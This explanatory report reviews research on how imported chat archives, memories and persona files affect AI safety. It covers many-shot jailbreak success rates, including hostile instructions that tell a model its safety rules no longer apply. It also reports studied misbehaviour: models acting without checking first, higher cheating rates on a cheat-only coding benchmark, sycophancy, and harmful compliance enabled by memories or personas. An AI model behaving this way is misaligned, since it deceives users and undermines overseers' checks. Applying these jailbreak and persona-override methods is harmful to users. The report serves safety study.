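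Each prompt opened with an instruction. One version was an ordinary request to be a helpful chatbot. Two were hostile, including one that told the model its safety rules no longer applied. With the ordinary instruction, even harmful examples had little effect until the context was more than half full. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | No examples | 256 harmful examples (about 64,000 tokens) | 512 harmful examples (about 128,000 tokens) |
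|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.5% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 4% | 78% |

This looks quite different from the steady rise in the 2024 study. These models support contexts of up to about 128,000 tokens, so the jump in the last column may come more from running a model at its context limit than from anything it learned from the examples.

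Kim and colleagues also varied the length of the examples, this time with a hostile instruction in place. Against Qwen2.5 7B, attacks with 128 long examples that filled the context window succeeded 92% of the time, while attacks with 128 shorter examples that filled a quarter of it succeeded 4% of the time. They concluded that the length of the context matters more than the number of examples. Llama 3.1 70B fits that conclusion less well, because attacks with 128 very short examples, totaling about 8,000 tokens, succeeded 68% of the time.

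Kim and colleagues found that the topic of the examples made no consistent difference, whereas Anil and colleagues had found in 2024 that a mix of topics helped the attack. Kim and colleagues suspect that the data explain the disagreement. They took most of their harmful examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones. If models learn less from harmful material they have already seen, Kim's examples may have been unusually weak. That might also explain why the attack never worked on Llama 3.1 8B under the ordinary instruction, although Chen and colleagues found the same model easy to attack.

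More surprisingly, harmless text could also help an attack. The next table gives the success rates for Llama 3.1 70B with the hostile instruction, which on its own succeeded only about 3% of the time.

| Filler | About 8,000 tokens | About 64,000 tokens | About 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 2.0% | 4.0% | 84.8% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 44.5% | 0% | 33.1% |
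| One harmless exchange, repeated | 68.4% | 21.2% | 84.5% |
| Essays by the investor Paul Graham | 91.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Meaningless placeholder Latin | 56.0% | 29.3% | 95.3% |

Kim and colleagues take results like these as a sign that safety training becomes unreliable in long contexts, whatever the contexts contain. The results do show that harmless filler can help an attack, but not that more text is more dangerous. The essays helped attacks most at about 8,000 tokens and least at 128,000. A single harmless exchange of about 250 tokens raised the rate from 3% to 83%, which can hardly be an effect of length. The paper also describes harmless examples as more effective than harmful ones at every length for Llama models, but its figures for the 70B model show that harmful examples were more effective when the context window was full.

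Other models behaved differently. With a full window, Llama 3.1 8B's rate stayed at or below about 5% with every filler. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can handle far longer contexts than the open models, was most vulnerable to the essays at a moderate length, where the rate was 49%. At the longest length tested, it was below 1%.

Before assistant training, Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples and resisted harmless ones. Assistant training reversed this pattern. Kim and colleagues suggest that a run of willing answers teaches the model to keep answering, regardless of the subject. An ordinary chat archive is mostly a run of willing answers, so this idea is worth testing properly.

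Kim and colleagues never combined harmless filler with the ordinary instruction, so the paper has no result for the case that matters most here, which is roughly an honest user's archive. Every harmless-filler result comes from a prompt designed to make the model break its rules. The judge, GPT-4o, may also have inflated the success rates. Its instructions said that a model which agreed to a request had probably given a harmful answer, so a reply that agreed but offered nothing useful could count as a success. However, GPT-4o matched the correct label on 96% of a 500-item check.

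### Results on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the harmless-filler tests on the leading models of 2026. The closest work on more recent models gives mixed results. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks that required tools such as web search, with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens placed after the task, GPT-5 kept refusing at a very high rate at every length. GPT-4.1-nano refused more as the padding grew, from about 5% of tasks to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast refused less, falling from about 80% to either 10% or 40% (the paper's abstract and main text give different figures).

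Grok's drop in refusals is less alarming than it sounds, because by 200,000 tokens the model was also scoring zero on harmless tasks. Performance declined more slowly when Hadeliya and colleagues put the padding before the user's request, which is where an imported history would be.

Longer inputs can make a model refuse more or less often, and refusals sometimes rise over long role-play conversations. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) cites a benchmark, LongSafety, on which models became less safe as inputs grew longer. But those inputs were only about 5,000 tokens, which is very short compared with a chat archive.

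*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. The 15 frontier models it tested generally refused harmful requests that were stated openly. They did worse when the request was neutral and they had to piece together the harmful goal from fragments scattered through the context, particularly a long one. More reasoning before answering helped somewhat. An honest archive is unlikely to contain such fragments, so the result for open requests is the one that applies to most imports.

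### What developers report about long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

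This evidence is valuable because it comes from a deployed product, but OpenAI gave no rates. A long conversation also differs from a short one in more than length. The user may have pressed the same point repeatedly, and the assistant may already have made concessions. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), every model complied more often as a simulated user kept pushing for harmful help. The model's earlier concessions stayed in the context and may have encouraged later ones, so we can't attribute the increase to length alone. An ordinary history, such as two years of requests for dinner ideas, contains no such pressure.

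In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported that safe responses in its own tests of difficult long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It didn't publish the starting rates, so it is hard to tell how often the safeguards still fail.

Part of the change is "safety summaries", short factual notes about warning signs in earlier chats. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

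These results show that history can make an assistant safer. OpenAI keeps the summaries separate from ordinary memory, so a person who asks ChatGPT for their memories and gives the answer to another assistant probably won't transfer the summaries. A full archive would still contain the original conversations, including anything that should make the new assistant more careful.

### How an imported archive differs from a many-shot prompt

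In 2024, consumer apps gave Anil and colleagues no way to insert invented dialogue. Gemini's archive import weakens that barrier because it accepts a long dialogue from outside and lets the user continue it. An imported archive is a many-shot prompt only if several other conditions are met.

The old assistant's replies have to survive the import. They do in Gemini's archive route and mostly don't in Claude's.

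Large numbers of the replies also have to be in the context window. When a reviewer tried the import feature for Tom's Guide's *Google just fixed the biggest problem with leaving ChatGPT*, Gemini didn't automatically treat all the imported chats as active context. To bring back a chat about an Italian vacation, the reviewer had to ask for it, and sometimes had to add a detail such as the name of a restaurant. This is one person's experience at launch, but it suggests that a new chat normally draws on a small part of an archive at most.

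The closest evidence on whether a model treats another assistant's words as its own is a test that Anthropic described in December 2025. Newer Claude models had to continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that older Claude models had begun and sometimes handled badly. Anthropic explains that the model takes the earlier dialogue for its own and tries to stay consistent with it, which makes changing direction harder.

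Google hasn't said whether it presents the imported replies as Gemini's earlier turns. If it does, Gemini would be in much the same position. Labeling the replies differently might not help much, since relabeling the speakers did little to stop the many-shot attack.

The biggest difference between an ordinary archive and a many-shot prompt is still the content, because the archive has few or no harmful answers and probably some refusals. Deliberately altered histories are a separate matter. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) showed in *PANDAS* that changes to an invented dialogue can make it considerably more effective than a plain many-shot prompt.

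### One archive, three routes

No published study appears to have measured refusals before and after someone used a commercial import tool. The Tom's Guide trial was about convenience. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* measured how useful memories remain after a change of model, and used idealized memory formats instead of real products. The conclusions below are therefore inferred from experiments on other things.

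Suppose an archive has 300 exchanges, and in 30 of them the old assistant gave an answer that the new one would refuse to give. That is much worse than most people's archives. If the exchanges average about 245 tokens each, as Kim's harmless examples did, the archive comes to about 73,500 tokens. The entry lengths in the table, 25 tokens each, are also invented.

| Route | Text added to the context | Bad answers in view | Main concern |
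|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues all 300 exchanges as one chat | About 73,500 tokens | 30 | The model follows the old assistant's example |
| The software searches the archive and loads three exchanges | About 735 tokens | 0 to 3 | The search favors bad answers on the same subject |
| A model reduces the archive to 20 entries | About 500 tokens | 0 | An entry turns a single request into a general rule |

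Continuing the chat comes closest to a many-shot attack. With 32 harmful examples in the prompt and no ordinary exchanges to dilute them, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to between 4% and 18% of requests, depending on the category. Several newer models did so only about 10% of the time after 256 examples. Thirty bad answers among 270 ordinary ones would therefore probably have a modest effect on a good current model. The order could matter more than the total. If the bad answers come at the end, after a gradual escalation, the new assistant takes over a conversation that is already heading in the wrong direction, as in Anthropic's test.

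Without the bad answers, length is the only remaining factor. About 73,500 tokens would fill only a small part of a million-token window, so the failures that Kim and colleagues saw at the very end of a 128,000-token window are a poor basis for predicting what would happen.

Search reduces the number of examples to three, and Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to at most 1.2% of requests even after eight examples. But search selects passages related to the current request, so if a user returns to a subject on which the old assistant was lax, all three could be bad answers. Three is still a small number, and the passages may be labeled as search results, though a model that relies on style could give that label little weight.

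Reducing the archive to entries removes the examples, so it is probably the safest route for many-shot effects. For other kinds of behavior, the best available evidence suggests otherwise. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compared transcripts of harmless sessions with notes the same model wrote about them. In one experiment, a model did a small coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The researchers then gave a new session either the transcript or the note, along with a simulated high-stakes task in which checking first would have revealed a problem.

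Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never acted without checking. With a transcript, they acted without checking in 10% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task. Notes usually led to higher rates, 66% to 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35% to 58% for Opus 4.7. On tasks where the model applied a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, transcripts could raise the rate as much as notes did.

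The notes tended to drop the circumstances of the original request. The researchers compared 599 notes with what the user had said and rated 93% of them as broader. For example, a remark about one cleanup job became a standing preference never to be asked.

Liang and colleagues found a similar effect with notes from sessions in which a model had correctly updated outdated software tests. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% on a benchmark of coding problems that can only be passed by cheating, though Claude Fable 5's rate barely changed.

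These experiments measured unsafe actions and cheating, not refusals. They also used sessions designed to produce a particular preference, and the researchers loaded the resulting memory into every new session. Even so, they are the clearest evidence that a harmless history can change what a current model does, and they suggest how an import could worsen the problem. If one impatient remark in 300 exchanges becomes one of 20 memory entries, its share of the record rises from 0.3% to 5%. It also loses the surrounding conversation, which would have shown how little the user meant by it.

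Careful wording would help with some of this, but the transcript results show that a model can also apply a correctly worded memory too widely. The breadth of a note didn't consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions, so a person reading 20 sensible-looking entries might not be able to tell which one will cause trouble.

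## How true personal memories can make harmful requests look justified

A remembered fact about the user can change what an assistant will do, even if the memory entry contains no instruction. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect intent legitimation. Harmless facts about a person lead the model to assume an innocent purpose, and it then answers a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse.

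The first example is a simulated user called Audrey, who likes hiking. A model with no memory of her refuses a malicious request. With her memories in the context window, it mistakes the same request for a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions. Across a standard set of harmful requests, Audrey's memories raised the attack success rate from 1.4% to 5.8%, even though this scenario has no attacker.

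A person who knew Audrey might make the same assumption, and would usually be right, because someone's history is evidence about what they mean. Liking the outdoors makes a question about fire a little more likely to be innocent, but it doesn't make dangerous instructions less dangerous. A model that gives the history too much weight will provide the instructions.

### How PS-Bench measures the effect

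Guo and colleagues built a benchmark, PS-Bench, to find out how common this is. It has ten simulated users, each with a history of many conversations about routines, hobbies, work and plans. The conversations come from LoCoMo, a public dataset for testing long-term memory. None contains anything harmful.

Five memory systems (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU) stored selected information from each history and fetched three memories for every new request. Five models answered 750 harmful requests, mostly from existing safety tests, in eight categories such as self-harm, financial crime and hate speech. For comparison, each model also answered the same requests under the same general prompt without any of the user's information.

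Memory raised the average attack success rate in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The relative increase ran from 15.8% to 243.7%, which sounds more dramatic than the absolute figures:

| Model | No memory | With memory (lowest to highest of five systems) | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% | 69% to 102% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% | 16% to 28% |
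| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% | 69% to 112% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% | 62% to 158% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% | 138% to 244% |

The increases range from less than 4 percentage points to about 22. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the largest increase, partly because it started so low. Without memory it was much safer than GPT-4o-mini, but with LDAgent's memories it was slightly less safe.

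Some categories are worse than the averages suggest. On self-harm requests, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a harmful answer 1% of the time without memory and between 20% and 40% of the time with it. OpenAI's safety summaries made harmful answers less common, but they are designed to record warning signs, whereas the memories in PS-Bench are whatever a general-purpose system selected to store.

### Which memories do the most damage

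To see which memories mattered, Guo and colleagues wrote extra conversations on five themes: irritability, depression, disease, lack of money and loneliness. They added five conversations on a theme to each of two suitable users' histories and left the harmful requests unchanged. The attack success rate rose mainly for requests that matched the theme. In other categories, it stayed about the same or fell.

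Guo and colleagues conclude that the match between a memory and a request triggers the effect, rather than the amount of memory. The match plausibly matters, since a remembered money problem gives a user a reason to ask about a financial trick but not about drugs. But the experiment doesn't show that the amount is irrelevant, because the systems fetched only three memories per request, however long the history was.

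Another test in the same paper did vary the number of memories. With GPT-4o-mini, the average rate rose from 23.1% with no memories to 25–26% with one and 31–32% with ten. The change varied widely by type of request. With ten memories, the rate for self-harm requests rose from 16% to 27% or 28%, depending on the memory system, and the rate for medical requests roughly doubled, while the rate for requests about abuse fell slightly. One possible explanation for both results is that a larger set of memories is more likely to include one that suits the request.

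The way a system writes its memories also mattered. Mem0, which stores short and fairly abstract notes, had the lowest rate on four of the five models. Systems that keep detailed episodes often did worse, presumably because an episode contains details that can make a request look reasonable. For example, an account of last weekend's camping trip can make a request look more justified than a note that the user "enjoys the outdoors" would. The exception was GPT-4o, where A-Mem had the lowest rate even though it keeps detailed entries. On every model, even the best system was still clearly worse than no memory at all.

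Some systems also maintain an explicit profile of the user's character. Adding these persona fields to the memories raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 28.1% to 33.6% with LDAgent and from 28.7% to 35.4% with MemOS. Self-harm and medical requests were again among the categories that rose most. Guo and colleagues suggest that the profile makes the model more likely to accommodate the user. An imported file often contains such a profile, since the import prompts include instructions for the old assistant to describe the user.

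The effect also depends on who the user is. For a harder version of the test, a language model wrote 1,986 requests that fitted each user's life and hid a harmful aim behind an ordinary-looking purpose. With Qwen3-235B and MemOS, the average rate on these requests was 29%, compared with 11% without memory. For Deborah, who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant emotionally, it rose from 16% to 41%. For Evan, whose conversations were mostly about daily routine, it rose from 7% to 16%. Each user had different requests, so their histories don't fully explain the gap between them.

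An honest user would be unlikely to send requests like these. They are closer to another case in *Beyond Similarity* (2026), in which a user deliberately mentions harmless-looking hobbies, plans or jobs so that a later harmful request will seem legitimate. The assistant can't easily tell the two cases apart, because the stored text might be identical. Such a user could import a file instead of building up the history through conversation, which would take more effort.

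### What happens inside the model

Guo and colleagues also found the direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that best separated a set of plainly harmful requests from a set of ordinary harmless ones. Without memory, the benchmark's harmful requests were close to the harmful set. When A-Mem added memories, the same requests moved toward the harmless side.

This resembles the drift that Chen and colleagues saw as they added harmful examples, and we would expect it if the model interpreted the request as more innocent.

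This is still fairly weak evidence of the cause. The measurement covers one small model and one memory system, and it lacks a comparison with irrelevant text of the same length, which might also have moved the requests. Even with A-Mem's memories, Qwen3-8B gave no harmful answer to 78% of the requests.

### How far to trust the figures

The biggest doubt is whether legitimation explains the whole increase. The paper prints the memories that each system fetched when Audrey asked about ways to end her life. Mem0's three notes include one that the user would look at a tip and another that they had "learned lots of techniques". LDAgent's summaries mention sushi, fishing and a knee injury. It is hard to see how any of these could make the request look justified. If memories like these also weaken refusals, legitimation is not the only cause.

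One possible explanation is the kind of relationship the histories describe. LoCoMo's conversations are between two people, and PS-Bench recasts one of them as the assistant. As a result, the user plans a hike with the assistant and their dogs in one memory, and the assistant enjoys wine tasting in another. A model that reads these memories may start to behave like an old friend, who would talk more freely than an assistant. Real ChatGPT exports would mostly lack such memories, though people with AI companions may have many of them.

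The harmful requests also range from grave ones to ones closer to gossip, such as asking how to get somebody fired, so a rate of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers were dangerous. The benchmark also scores every answer as equally wrong whoever is asking, although a user's profession might be a good reason to say more, in medicine for example.

An automatic detector scored the replies. It agreed with human judgments on 96.3% of 160 sampled replies, so it is probably not the main source of error. The no-memory figures may be less reliable. They are whole percentages in every category, which is what a single run of 100 requests would produce. If so, a 1% baseline could reflect one bad answer.

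Guo and colleagues acknowledge that part of their data is synthetic and that they tested each request alone, without a conversation in which the model might have asked what the user wanted. None of the five models is among the leading ones in late 2026. The effect was consistent across 25 combinations, so it was probably real for that generation of models, but its size in current assistants is unknown.

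### Agreeing with the user because of what they once said

Most people never send a harmful request, but they do ask for advice and facts, where memory causes a milder and much more common failure. Models tend toward sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy, and a stored belief can trigger it even when the user doesn't repeat the belief.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in *PersistBench* by putting between 4 and 16 memories about an invented user into the system prompt and then asking a question. In 200 cases, the memories included a belief or trait that should not have affected an objective answer. In another 200, some memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life, to test whether they would intrude on the reply. A further 100 cases checked that the models could still use helpful memories.

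Each model answered each of the 400 risky questions three times, and a single bad reply counted as a failure. By that measure, the median failure rate was 97.8% for sycophancy and 53% for unrelated memories. The single-try rates are lower, as the table shows for four of the models.

| Model | Unrelated memory: one try | Unrelated memory: any of three | Sycophancy: one try | Sycophancy: any of three |
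|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18% | 76% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Grok 4 | 55% | 86% | 99% | 100% |
| Median of all 18 | 28% | 53% | 87% | 97.8% |

The benchmark deliberately consists of hard cases. The researchers used a search procedure that repeatedly rewrote the memories and questions to find versions that made three test models fail, then checked the results on three others. These failure rates therefore don't estimate how often an ordinary conversation will go wrong. For sycophancy, the check on the other three models made little difference, because the models were already failing at least 80% of the time before it.

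Two control experiments show that the memories were largely responsible for the failures. When five of the models answered the sycophancy questions without memories, the average failure rate fell to about 30%. That figure may still be too high, because the automatic judge could see the memories and may have counted coincidental agreement with them as sycophancy. In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the memories with another user's for a sample of 50 questions of each type. Sycophancy fell to between 6% and 42%, depending on the model, and intrusion fell to between 2% and 20%.

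The judge was less reliable than the one in PS-Bench. Its pass-or-fail verdicts matched a human's about 78% of the time. When it flagged a reply for letting an unrelated memory intrude, the human agreed only 68% of the time, so the true intrusion rates are probably somewhat lower. Its ranking of the models agreed well with human preferences, which makes the large gap between GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 more believable than either model's exact score.

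In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that better search, fetching only the right memories, would fix less than half of the problem. They tested seven memory systems on five kinds of task, including factual questions, cases where a memory conflicts with the evidence, and cases where the user's preference has changed. For three of the systems, running on Qwen3-8B, 61% to 62% of all errors came from the model misusing a relevant memory after the system had retrieved it.

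In one example, a user who has always associated Australia with Sydney asks for the capital. The memory is relevant to the question, so a search will find it, but it isn't evidence about the answer. On factual questions like this, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74% of the time without memory and 56% to 63% of the time with it, depending on the memory system.

Outdated preferences also caused errors. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 53% of the time when Mem0 fetched only a user's new preference, but only 26% of the time when it fetched the old one too. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash handled these updates far better, but an imported list could easily contain several years of outdated preferences.

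### Why a short note can be worse than the whole conversation

Mem0's brief notes did comparatively well in PS-Bench but badly on sycophancy. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated short conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science or medicine, or defends a dubious moral rule. They then asked models a related question with a clear right answer and counted how often a model that had answered correctly on its own switched to the user's view.

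On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation and 41.2% of the time when it had only Mem0's notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. Mem0's notes on these questions averaged 47 tokens, or about two sentences. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

Bensal and colleagues attribute most of this to the system's notes, which record what the user believes but omit the assistant's replies. In a variant where the assistant firmly disagreed with the user, Mem0's rate was 42.1%, almost the same as the 43.7% when the assistant was supportive. Zep, another memory system, appears to keep more of the assistant's side, and its rate dropped from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant disagreed. When the user conceded the point, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%, because it recorded the user's change of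 mind.

The label on the text also made a difference. The sycophancy rate on moral questions was 12.6% when the researchers pasted the whole conversation into a plain prompt, and 21.4% when they presented the same conversation as stored memories. A statement evidently influences a model more when it is presented as something known about the user.

Short memory notes therefore make harmful requests look less justified, because they contain little of the vivid detail that could serve as an excuse, but they make mistaken beliefs more convincing, because they leave out objections.

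Memory can also make a model disagree too much. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, a user described a painful event and asked for kindness, or complained that uncritical feedback had let errors through. The model's notes on these sessions then changed how it judged the user's work in a new session. After the requests for kindness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of two poems 55% of the time when it was the user's, up from 21%. After the complaints, Claude Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, did so 54% of the time. As with the requests to stop asking for confirmation, the models applied a remark about one situation to unrelated work.

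### What an honest import could do on the first day

None of these researchers used a commercial import tool, so everything here about imports is an inference from their results.

A new account normally starts with no memories. The assistant learns about the user over weeks or months, so the effects of memory can grow only as memories accumulate. An import skips this period. Going from no memories to ten raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful answers by eight or nine percentage points, and in a model that responds similarly, an imported list could cause that increase before the user's first real question. The old service may well have had the same weakness, in which case the import would transfer the risk rather than create it. But someone who chose the new assistant because it seemed more careful would have judged it by how it behaves without their memories.

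Importing memories could also make sycophancy worse. Suppose a user once told ChatGPT that week-long fasts are good for everyone, and ChatGPT objected. A summary might reduce this to "The user believes in the benefits of extended fasting." Anthropic's import prompt asks for the user's own words where possible and doesn't ask for the old assistant's disagreements, so the belief is more likely to be imported than the objection. The new assistant would then read a true statement about the user, with no sign that the belief was ever questioned.

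Sensitive facts seem the most likely to cause intent legitimation, and about half of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues examined contained psychological information. Claude's default rule against storing health information should filter out some of this during import, which might reduce the effect on self-harm and medical requests. The rule would help less with memories about money troubles or loneliness, unless Claude also treated those as sensitive.

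Gemini's archive import might do better on sycophancy because it includes the old assistant's objections. But if a search returns only the passage where the user states the belief, without enough of the surrounding conversation, the archive may be little better than a note. An archive also preserves any bad answers the old assistant gave and the detailed episodes that seemed to do the most harm in PS-Bench, so the best format for one of these problems may be the worst for another.

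## Persona files and drift away from the assistant character

Most memory entries describe the user, but a persona file describes the assistant, so it can compete with the character that the developers trained.

A model can drift from the assistant character because its initial training teaches it to predict all kinds of text, and a model that can predict what a pirate or a lawyer would say next can also speak as one. Developers then train it to play one character, a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. *The Assistant Axis* sets out this view and concludes that the later training moves a model into the assistant's region of a larger space of characters but ties it there only loosely. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite a related argument that developers never fully specify the assistant, so the model fills the gaps with patterns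 from its training data.

### Finding the assistant inside a model

*The Assistant Axis* studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and consultant, and asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They discarded the replies in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged its activations over the rest to get a vector for each role. They also recorded the model answering as itself.

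Then they looked for the directions in which the role vectors differed most. The main direction was almost the same in all three models. Characters such as ghosts, bards and tricksters were at one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was very close to the edge of the second group. It was nearer the middle on the other leading directions.

The Assistant Axis itself is a simple difference between two averages:

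v = (average activations as the assistant) − (average activations across all fully played roles)

Projecting the current activations onto v gives the model's position on the axis. A high value means the model is in its usual assistant state, and a low value means it is closer to the other characters.

The researchers also changed the model's position directly, by adding or subtracting a multiple of v while it wrote. When Qwen was playing an economist and they asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After a push away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made the models mystical or theatrical. So the axis affects which character the model plays, and isn't just a by-product of the words it uses.

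Part of the axis seems to predate assistant training. Pushing the base versions of Gemma and Llama toward the assistant end made them describe their purpose more as therapists and consultants would. The trained assistant apparently builds on helpful human characters that the model had already learned from its training text.

The study also shows that a persona can strongly affect whether a model refuses. Prompts that assigned a persona likely to cooperate with harm got harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Those personas came from a jailbreak dataset, so the figures are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a file describing a kind and slightly sarcastic companion.

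### Which conversations cause drift

To measure drift without a jailbreak, the researchers had another model play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like support, and the philosophy of AI. The tested model had no system prompt.

All three models stayed within the assistant's range throughout the coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened whether GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2 played the user.

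Models drifted from the assistant character most when the user confided something painful, pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded to know what their experience was like, or asked for writing in a particular voice. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept them in that character.

The user's latest message had the most influence on where the model's next reply fell on the axis. The message's meaning explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. This suggests that the model's earlier position has little effect on its next one, although a user's latest message also depends on the earlier conversation.

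In one example, a prompt cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. After the user asked for a few ordinary explanations, Qwen returned to the assistant's range and then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. By the same logic, a person who imports two years of late-night confessions and then asks for a packing list will probably get the usual assistant, but someone who imports them to continue confessing may not.

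To test whether a model gives more harmful replies when it is further from the assistant character, the researchers opened each conversation with a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request after the model answered. They used 2,750 different openings and 440 harmful requests. The model's distance from the assistant character after the opening correlated moderately with the rate of harmful replies (r = 0.39 to 0.52), accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Harmful replies were very rare when the model was close to the assistant character. The role itself also mattered, since "demon" produced more harmful replies than "angel" even though the two were about equally far from the assistant.

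The researchers assigned the roles in this test, so it doesn't directly show that drift in an ordinary conversation causes harm. The paper's evidence for that comes from a few case studies. In one, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's growing delusions about AI consciousness. In another, it promised an isolated user its permanent company and never suggested talking to anyone else. The replies improved when the researchers limited the drift by changing the model's activations, which supports a causal link.

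The three models were not frontier models and did not use step-by-step reasoning in the tests, so current assistants may drift less. Still, the subjects that caused the most drift are the ones people tend to discuss with an AI companion, so a history of companion chats is probably more likely to cause drift than an archive of coding questions.

### What a growing conversation does to an assigned persona

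A company can also assign a persona, such as a patient tutor, through the system prompt. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether text from the user's side of the conversation could reverse such a persona. Their method, PHISH, adds text that consistently expresses the opposite personality and leaves the system prompt unchanged.

They tested eight models with three sets of personality questions, covering traits such as agreeableness and extraversion on a scale from 1 to 5. Their score is the average movement in the intended direction, as a percentage of the 4-point maximum. If a single targeted trait falls from 5 to 2, for example, the score is 75. Seven of the models scored between 52 and 96 on the three sets. ChatHaruhi, a model built for role-play, scored between 23 and 45, perhaps because its training had fixed its characters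 more firmly.

In a test on GPT-4o, each additional turn of such text moved the targeted trait further. Other traits moved with it, and the correlations between traits were stronger than in people. Openness and extraversion, for instance, had a correlation of 0.94 in the models and 0.43 in human studies. A file written to change one trait may therefore change several.

Unrelated filler hardly changed the scores, which never rose above about 7. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, harmless filler sometimes weakened refusals. The text also had to point consistently in one direction, and randomizing its answers greatly reduced the effect. An ordinary archive is unlikely to be that consistent, because its conversations go well on some days and badly on others.

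Sandhan and colleagues measured the personality a model expresses but did not test its refusals. Both their added text and their main test resembled a personality questionnaire, so some of the shift may be the model continuing a pattern of answers. In more realistic scenarios for tutoring, customer support and mental health, success rates reached about 30% on the more vulnerable models, well below most of the questionnaire scores.

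Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Personas?* that a model can also gradually lose its persona over a long conversation, with no attacker involved. They assigned eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models from the Gemma, Qwen, Nemotron and Gemini families. The persona stayed in the system message for more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews about the character's life, and others were ordinary tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers asked the model the same test questions at ten points in each dialogue.

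At the start, models with personas answered more unsafe requests than the same models without them. As the dialogues went on, they refused more of these requests and behaved more like the models without personas. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave an unsafe answer as Lestat at the start and refused the same question after 102 rounds.

The personas also refused more harmless requests from the start, and these refusals increased during the interviews. After 102 rounds as a character from a television drama, Gemma refused to help stage a massacre for a TV show, which it had been willing to do at the start. Refusals of harmless requests did not rise like this in the task dialogues, so the extra caution seems to depend on the conversation's subject as well as its length.

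The characters gradually lost their knowledge, style and consistency, and did so faster in the task dialogues. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished a persona from the plain model had fallen by 41%. The dialogues fitted comfortably within every model's context window, so the persona description was still available to the model. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description's influence. They used synthetic dialogues and an automated judge whose ratings agreed substantially, but not perfectly, with a human's.

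These results are compatible with PHISH. In both studies, the conversation weakened the persona set in the system prompt, and its content determined what replaced that persona. Text that pushed toward an opposite personality produced that personality, while ordinary tasks returned the model to its assistant character.

### Standing memory compared with old chats

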